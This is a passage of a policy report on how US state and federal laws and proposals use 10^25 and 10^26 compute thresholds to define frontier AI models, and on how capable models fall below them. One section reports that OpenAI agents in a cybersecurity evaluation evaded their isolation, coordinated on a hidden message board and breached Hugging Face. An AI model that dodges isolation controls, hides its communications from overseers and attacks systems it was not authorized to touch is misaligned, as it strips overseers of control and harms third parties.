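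| Company test | One model above 10^26, and revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each model, with audits from 2030 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model | Follow a safety protocol, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Much as in SB 53 |
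| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The same | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who may change the number | The attorney general, from 2027 | The Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | The Legislature | The Legislature |

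Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also uses 10^26. A proposed California ballot initiative used the same threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws.

States have a practical reason to copy one another's definitions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if five or ten more states wrote their own, developers would have to follow a dozen different sets of rules, and suggests that SB 53 could serve as a model. Even a better definition makes compliance harder if it differs from those of other states. Among other differences, New York had tried a distillation clause, which California never had.

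All three states use the 10^26 threshold, but their agreement is little evidence that the number is right. Legislators in New York and Illinois wanted to match California, whose legislators had taken the figure from Biden's executive order, where it was interim.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The enacted laws contain both a compute test and a revenue test. The revenue test reflects a different theory of AI regulation, in which the law should identify a few large AI companies and regulate their conduct instead of sorting their models one by one.

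Much of SB 53 concerns a company's conduct, such as protecting weights from theft, letting employees report dangers and managing the risks of models used in-house. A company does these things well or badly for all its models at once. Companies can also work around a model threshold. A developer can train one model with 9 × 10^25 operations, distill another from a larger one and spend heavily on inference for a third, and the danger may come from the three together. Total revenue or spending is harder to manipulate, and accountants already measure it. Better algorithms also make 10^26 a worse guide to a model's ability every year, but they don't change how well revenue or spending measures a company's size.

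The working group had two objections to company tests. Small organizations can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek showed, and even OpenAI and Anthropic are small by some conventional measures, such as headcount. Company tests can also cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 applies its revenue test only to companies that have already met the compute test, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue and a modest chatbot has no duties under the law. But a start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and sells nothing would still be in the lower tier, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world.

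Developers in the lower tier have few obligations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. For a smaller developer, the transparency report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries about models they use internally.

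The difference is even greater in enforcement, because the Act's civil penalties apply only to "a large frontier developer". A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under the Act, although employees who suffer retaliation can still sue. In practice, developers have duties once they cross the 10^26 threshold, but can be fined for ignoring them only if they also exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that total, which stops a rich parent company from using a subsidiary to avoid fines.

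A spending test would suit this theory better than a revenue test. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation. That would include the start-up with investors and no sales. Spending is also a better indicator than revenue of what a company is building, though it is less likely to appear in public accounts.

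The July draft of SB 53 went further toward regulating companies, because developing one large model brought all of a developer's models under the law. The September amendments removed that company-wide coverage, although they also raised the revenue test, which made the bill look more like company regulation. Some of the coverage remains in the whistleblower provisions, which protect employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including small ones.

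### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The compute threshold is almost certainly not what kept this breach outside California's law.

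OpenAI's recent models were among the few that analysts placed above 10^26 in 2025, and its newer ones are unlikely to be smaller. The obstacle is the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. This requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
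3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the breach, and no known damage comes near $1 billion, so the first three branches do not apply, regardless of the model's size. The fourth might, because agents that were supposed to be isolated got around a control by talking on a hidden board. The exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" probably does not help OpenAI, because the evaluation was testing hacking rather than deception. But a lawyer could argue either way about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only evaded it, and whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, or abolishing it, would not settle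 these questions.

The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the breach. Its third branch included loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", which fits a break-in that a company has to pay to clean up. Its fourth branch did not require an increase in catastrophic risk. Legislators removed both grounds for coverage in the September amendments, which limited several kinds of incident to those that cause physical harm or raise the risk of catastrophe.

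The law also covered the breach at least partly. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including models that circumvent oversight. The attorney general can seek a fine if the developer does not follow its framework.

The compute threshold does matter for other developers. If agents built on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations did the same thing, the statute would not require their developer to report it, even if people died. It encourages a report if the developer also has a model above the threshold, and it does not apply to a developer that has none. This gap will grow as smaller models become better at hacking, but it is not why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the reporting requirement.

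### The November 2026 reviews

Two reviews of California's approach appeared within eight days of each other in November 2026. Over the preceding year, according to Ziosi and colleagues, hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns".

A Carnegie report published on 10 November is a guide to implementing SB 53. It lists which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports among the early design decisions that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. The writers consider the law a first step and want the state to make sure that it hears about serious incidents. They are not neutral about the law's design. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report, and his co-writer Cuéllar helped lead the group and now works at Anthropic. Their framing of scope as a question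 about companies is still notable, because the working group advised against ordinary company-level tests in 2025.

The state's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The governor's press release for the review, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announces "baseline standards for all AI developers", set by the state instead of the companies. It also proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, emergency power to shut models down, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

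If the standards literally apply to all AI developers, the compute threshold would be irrelevant to the most basic duties. The state would probably still use a threshold to decide which models need independent testing, because testing every model at every stage would overwhelm the few organizations able to do it. Newsom is also now proposing duties heavier than some of those he vetoed in SB 1047, including shutdown and outside checks, for a much wider group of companies. That fits the idea that he objected in 2024 more to the duties than to the threshold, and that two years of incidents have changed his mind about them.

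These recommendations would take effect only if the Legislature enacted them. Until it does, California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

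## US federal orders and bills since the 2023 order was revoked

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but federal lawmakers and officials have kept writing definitions of it. Two bills repeat the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order, using the order's wording. Trump's June 2026 order sets no numerical threshold and lets the director of an intelligence agency decide which models qualify. Anthropic has asked Congress to adopt 10^25, the EU's threshold.

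### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill applies to any AI system trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Biden's order, which Trump had revoked eight months earlier, used the same words for its interim threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI bills from a Washington think tank, traces the high thresholds in American bills to Biden's order.

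The senators dropped Biden's lower threshold for biological models and, unlike California, did not require a model to have broad training data. A model trained only on DNA would therefore qualify if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

A developer above the threshold would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. It could not release the model until it complied, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. The program would estimate how likely a model was to escape control, help terrorists, or harm critical infrastructure, competition or labor markets. The bill does not require a model to reach any particular result, so a company that cooperated could release one that did badly. The department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules.

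The bill has no company-size test, and it treats anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. A ten-person start-up that substantially modified an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to join the program, and the department could ask it for training data it never had. This would burden small companies more directly than the 10^25 proposal that David Sacks attacked a year later.

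The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and, normally, the president signed it. The testing program would last seven years unless Congress renewed it, a long time to rely on a figure that Biden's order used as a stopgap.

Senator Marsha Blackburn may have copied more than the number from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Her 2026 U.S. Senate draft of a much longer technology bill has a title on AI systems that uses the same section names, "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

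### Trump's order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much milder.

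The order does not define a frontier model. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. They must use this process to determine "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated a 'covered frontier model'", with the director of the NSA making the determination after consulting other officials.

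The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Testing abilities directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because whether a model qualifies depends on how well it hacks rather than on its size. But the tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify, even though Biden's verbal definition covered both hacking and biological weapons.

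Developers also cannot see the threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the government could widen or narrow the order's scope without public notice. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but told PBS he was concerned that the government's process for choosing the models would be vague.

This vagueness does little harm while the scheme is voluntary, since a company that misjudges its model breaks no law, but it would do much more if Congress attached penalties to the designation. Because the test is classified, other lawmakers cannot copy it. California's Department of Technology, which must consider federal definitions when it reviews SB 53, will find little it can use in this one.

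The order was voluntary, but on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the government used its export-control powers to cut off non-Americans' access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the abandoned diffusion rule, the Commerce Department would have controlled exports of closed weights for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This time officials named two products, so they did not need a general definition of a frontier model.

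### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, returned to the 10^26 threshold in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as it does in California. The quoted phrase comes from Biden's order and had already appeared in a Senate bill, which also has a Republican sponsor.

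Obernolte and Trahan changed more of the text around the compute threshold. California requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, but their definition of a critical safety incident has no such condition. They also sorted developers by size, using both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit.
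- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department must also assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

The lower revenue figure averages less than $17 million a year, against the $500 million a year that triggers California's full duties. A lab above 10^26 that sells $20 million of services a year and spends $400 million a year on development would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not in California. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent only $200 million a year on AI would be a large developer in California but not under the federal bill. The federal test is better at covering companies that are building expensive models before they have many customers, although a lab with no sales would still escape the main duties.

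A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute and dollar figures but cannot lower them.

The Under Secretary's inability to lower the threshold below 10^26 operations fits badly with the bill's criteria. Each threshold must cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must take account of better algorithms and hardware when setting it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If they keep having the effect of doubling compute every nine months, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.6 × 10^25. An Under Secretary who found such models dangerous would have to ask Congress to change the threshold, and could use the evidence on algorithms only as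 a reason not to raise it.

The restriction addresses one early objection to the bill. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an analysis that accepted the bill would not kill open-source AI but raised the concern that a regulator could move the thresholds. The bill allows only moves that would release developers from its duties. The Under Secretary, who would also write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, could still make those duties heavier for the companies that remain covered.

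### Anthropic's case for 10^25

On 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump's order, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, as The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported. Its own proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is close to California's law in its definition of catastrophic risk but not in its scope. A developer would have duties only if it met both of these conditions:

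1. It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue", adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes this by saying that the rules should apply "only" to models above 10^25 from companies of that size. A company can meet the proposal's size test through either revenue or spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires both.

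| | Compute test | Company test | Who may change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | None; classified tests of hacking ability | None | The director of the NSA |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | An agency would review the criteria every year |
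| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | For the main duties, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The Commerce Department, upward only |

Anthropic says it based its scope on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". It does not show the calculation, but improvements in algorithms may explain the figure. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it improves tenfold in about two and a half years. By April 2026, Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore have covered roughly the same level of ability as Biden's 10^26 did when he signed his order in 2023. Models at that level may not be dangerous, since Biden's figure was itself a guess.

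Anthropic expects its compute threshold to become outdated. Its framework says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

Coverage under this definition also depends mostly on the size test. Chip time for 10^25 operations costs roughly $3–4 million in late 2026, so a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for about 250 such runs. Hardly any company that builds its own general models on that budget would fall below the compute threshold. The threshold mainly excludes companies that spend heavily on other kinds of AI, such as a carmaker working on self-driving, or that build products on other firms' models.

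### The October draft and Sacks's objection

On 16 October 2026 Politico published the text of a draft bill that it said Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws.

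David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, objected the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that smaller developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

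The hundredfold gap is plausible and may be too small. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If the largest training runs have grown 4.2-fold a year since then, they should now be near 4 × 10^27. The 10^25 threshold is clearly out of date as a description of the frontier.

But Anthropic chose the figure as an estimate of where danger begins, not as a description of the frontier, so the size of other companies' models is irrelevant. To rebut that reasoning, Sacks would need to show that models trained with 10^25 operations cannot cause the kinds of harm the proposal covers, but the reported remarks are about cost and competition.

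His prediction about start-ups is right if compute is the only test, since many of them can afford a 10^25 run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. One company may train several of these models, so the companies involved would still be far from most of Silicon Valley.

The size test in Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups. A start-up that trained a 10^25 model for $4 million would have no duties until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research. The spending condition would cover the exception, a laboratory with rich investors and no sales.

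Whether this reply also works for the October draft depends on how the draft defines a covered developer, which public descriptions leave unclear. 24/7 Wall St. says the draft treats models above 10^25 as frontier systems and does not mention a size test for developers. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), gives the $500 million and $1 billion figures but attributes them to the June framework. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it a "translation" of them into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

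The draft probably includes the size test, since a faithful translation of the framework would. But Cimino also said that the draft's language on state laws needed changes to match the framework's intentions, so the translation was not entirely faithful. If the draft lacks the test, Sacks is right about its text, and Anthropic could fix the problem by adding one sentence.

Even with the test, Sacks had some reason to say "eventually." The framework does not explain what counts as "AI-derived" revenue. If a software company with $3 billion in sales added an AI assistant to every product, it is unclear whether its subscriptions would count. As more established companies do this and train their own models, more of them could meet both conditions. These would be large firms, though, and the harm Sacks describes is to small ones. The rules could still affect small firms indirectly. Baker Botts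 expects safety testing and incident reporting requirements to shape future contracts, so it advises companies that buy AI tools to discuss both with their vendors.

Sacks's objection would also be weaker if a regulator could raise the number later. The framework proposes a yearly review of the criteria. But Mowshowitz reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found that the draft gave the government almost no power to write rules. If the government has no power to change the thresholds, it could not raise the figure or extend the bill to smaller companies by regulation.

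Most critics on the safety side objected to parts of Anthropic's draft bill other than the compute threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Cimino's four main criticisms concerned state laws, the power to block models, the size of the harm required, and whether the company had learned enough from the summer's incidents. By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

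If a rule also has a company-size test, 10^25 is a better threshold than 10^26. It covers few additional companies, and it includes smaller models from companies that can easily afford to test them. Without a size test, a 10^25 threshold would impose the costs Sacks describes on developers with a few million dollars to spend.

### Whether to count compute at all

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI that summer, and Yo Shavit, who had proposed in 2023 that governments monitor chips to verify limits on large training runs, debated online whether regulation should use training compute at all. Shavit favored keeping it. Their thread linked to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It argues that compute thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. In this view, a threshold's main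 value is that it exempts developers below it, and critics who want to abolish it in the name of innovation may end up with rules that cover more companies.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, rather than models above a compute threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, and their products also change quickly. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around its models and the computing power used to run them, neither of which is included in a training total, and that several models may work together in one system. They doubt that letting an agency update the threshold would solve the problem, because choosing new criteria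 would also be difficult.

Their argument is strong on how to regulate a company once a law covers it, but weaker on which companies to cover. A spending test alone cannot distinguish a laboratory building general models from a carmaker or drug company with an equally large AI budget. A lawmaker could exclude those firms with a verbal definition of general-purpose AI, but someone would then have to apply it to each company. A low compute threshold excludes many of those firms using a figure their engineers already have. A threshold used this way does not have to measure danger accurately. If the law also has a size test, the threshold can stay well below the frontier without covering small developers.

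Ramakrishnan called Anthropic's October draft "astonishingly bad". But the framework behind it already partly matches his position, because whether the duties apply to a company depends largely on its revenue and research budget.

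## Capable models trained below the thresholds

A compute threshold works only if the models regulators want to examine exceed it. In 2023 that was a fairly safe assumption, because the most capable models had also taken the most compute to train. Developers have since trained several leading models with less compute than rival models or their own earlier ones, and some of these fall below 10^26 or even 10^25.

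### How many models are above each threshold

In the latest full count, from around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that were probably below the threshold but may have reached it. Versions built on the same pretrained model count once.

Only two of the 33 models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative and thinks the real one could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Eight other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, only a judgement that they exceeded 10^25, so some may also have exceeded 10^26.

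Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that, if past trends continue, about 30 "notable" models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Notable models are those that are widely used, highly cited, very expensive or otherwise important. The forecast first projects the largest training run of each year from the money spent on its chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that the sizes of other models, relative to the largest, will follow roughly the same pattern as they have since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

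The uncertainty is large. For the start of 2027, the low scenario gives about 10 models and the high one about 80. For 2030, the range is 61 to 528. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 has a similarly wide range, from 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

The largest known training runs have grown more slowly than the 4.6-fold a year assumed in the middle forecast for 10^26. A summary on Epoch AI's website, which links to data from as late as July 2026, still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), cites a New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's training took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, fifty million times as many as GPT-1's, which works out to about 9 × 10^26.

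GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the training compute of OpenAI's flagship grew about 43-fold in three and a half years, or slightly less than threefold a year. At the forecast's rate of 4.6-fold a year, Astra would have taken about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The forecast of 30 models is therefore probably too high, though it could still be right because some developers publish nothing.

### Estimating what developers do not publish

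Only one of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, Inflection-2, has a directly published training-compute total. Epoch's researchers estimated the others from whatever the developers had disclosed. If they knew the parameters and training tokens, or the chips and running time, they used the two standard calculations. They grade nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision.

Epoch AI sometimes had only a developer's remark about cost to work from. Anthropic had suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that covers almost the entire gap between the European and American thresholds.

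For many models with undisclosed training compute, the researchers estimated it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark with data, they plotted the scores of models with known compute against that compute, fitted an S-shaped curve, and read off the compute that matched the score of the model in question. They then took the median of the estimates.

Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek's V2 is 4.6 times too high. The method will overstate compute for any model trained more efficiently than those used to draw the curve.

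An estimate made this way also cannot help settle whether compute tracks capability, because the method assumes it does. Epoch AI did not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how much computing they do while answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so a regulator in 2026 could not use the method to check many of the totals developers declare.

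### DeepSeek, GPT-5 and Claude

DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3, which it released in December 2024, for outsiders to do the sum. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

(Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much and well above the European threshold.)

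In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning added a fifth to the compute, as it did for the closely related R1-Zero, R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations in total, less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one. Yet California's legislative staff named R1 as an example of a modern frontier model in 2025.

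V3 also gives a rough idea of how fast methods were improving. It was better than the original GPT-4, came out 21 months later and used about a sixth of the compute. That implies efficiency improved at least 2.9-fold a year, although one pair of models from two companies can't establish a general rate.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article adds that earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining.

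Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. If that is right, GPT-5's pretraining was below 10^26. Reinforcement learning may still have brought GPT-5's total above 10^26, since Transformer reports that the cost of post-training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. Other analysts placed recent OpenAI models above 10^26 in autumn 2025.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a limited supply of chips explained OpenAI's choice. He estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000. On Clark's assumptions of 8-bit precision and 40% efficiency, 200,000 H100s perform 1.2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, so 200,000 is a reasonable estimate. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments, and training a model to reason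 offered comparable gains with much less compute. xAI, by contrast, gave Grok 4 more pretraining than any other model at the time, but by Transformer's account it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a Chinese newswire report.

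McCandlish's statement is the most direct evidence that a 10^26 threshold misses leading models, but it is self-reported. He named no models and did not explain his counting method. If he counted only pretraining, some of the models could be above 10^26 under California's law, which includes reinforcement learning. His claim about "most" models also depends on how he counted releases that share one pretraining run. He gave no lower bound, so some of the models could be below 10^25.

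The claim fits what Anthropic has said before. When the company endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but added that "there is always a risk that some powerful models may not be covered" (quoted in *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn). Anthropic has since asked Congress for a threshold of 10^25, so the disclosure helps its case. If the disclosure is accurate, most of the company's 2026 models are exempt from the reports that SB 53 requires for each frontier model, though a single model above 10^26 is enough to make Anthropic subject to the law.

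McCandlish's statement can be true even if leading models used close to 10^27 operations, the figure given with Sacks's objection to Anthropic's proposal. Astra is close to that figure, and "most" leaves room for a few much larger Claude models. But the largest models and the leading models are then no longer the same group. Some of the systems competing for the lead in 2026 apparently used less than a ninth of Astra's training compute.

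### How capability comes apart from the count

A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given capability. Mixture-of-experts models such as V3 save compute by using only some of their parameters for each token. Other methods reach the same capability with less training data. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind architecture that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. By the six-operations formula, training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens takes a sixth of the compute.

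Many such gains compound. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in three years. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which happens to be about what R1 took. The threefold rate is an assumption, and Epoch AI reports estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

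| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 10^26 model from 2023 | What 10^26 in 2026 is worth at 2023 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2.5-fold (a doubling every nine months) | 6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 5.3-fold | 7 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

At every rate except the slowest, a developer could now match a 10^26 model from 2023 without reaching the European threshold. The last column also makes McCandlish's statement more plausible. At threefold a year, training a model in 2026 with 9 × 10^25 operations is equivalent to using about 2.4 × 10^27 at 2023 efficiency, more than a hundred times GPT-4's training compute. The rates probably overstate the newer models' gains somewhat, because developers measure progress on public tests and also train with those tests in mind.

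Distillation lets a small model gain ability from computation that nobody counts in its training total. Suppose a company uses a model that runs a trillion parameters for each token to write two trillion tokens of training text. Writing the text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

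If the synthetic text stayed private, the European Commission would count the compute used to generate it and the compute used to train the small model, about 5 × 10^24 in total. It would not count the training of the large model, which might have taken 10^27. California's law does not mention synthetic data, so a developer there might report only the 8 × 10^23 used to train the small model. Either figure is below both thresholds. The small model would probably be worse than the large one at most things, but it could come close on the subjects the text covered.

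Compute used for reinforcement learning, by contrast, counts toward the total in both Europe and California. Reinforcement learning weakens the thresholds by changing how much ability a model gains per operation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, depending on the skill of the developer's post-training team.

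Training-compute totals exclude the compute used to run a model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the user has it reason for 20,000 tokens, repeats this a hundred times and keeps the best result, the answer takes 4 × 10^17 operations, two thousand times as many, with the same weights and the same training total. A user with a large budget can therefore get results from a model that its developer never saw in testing, and a training-compute threshold set at any level would not account for the difference.

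### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

In her July 2024 paper, Sara Hooker doubted that training compute was a good proxy for risk and expected thresholds based on it to become obsolete quickly.

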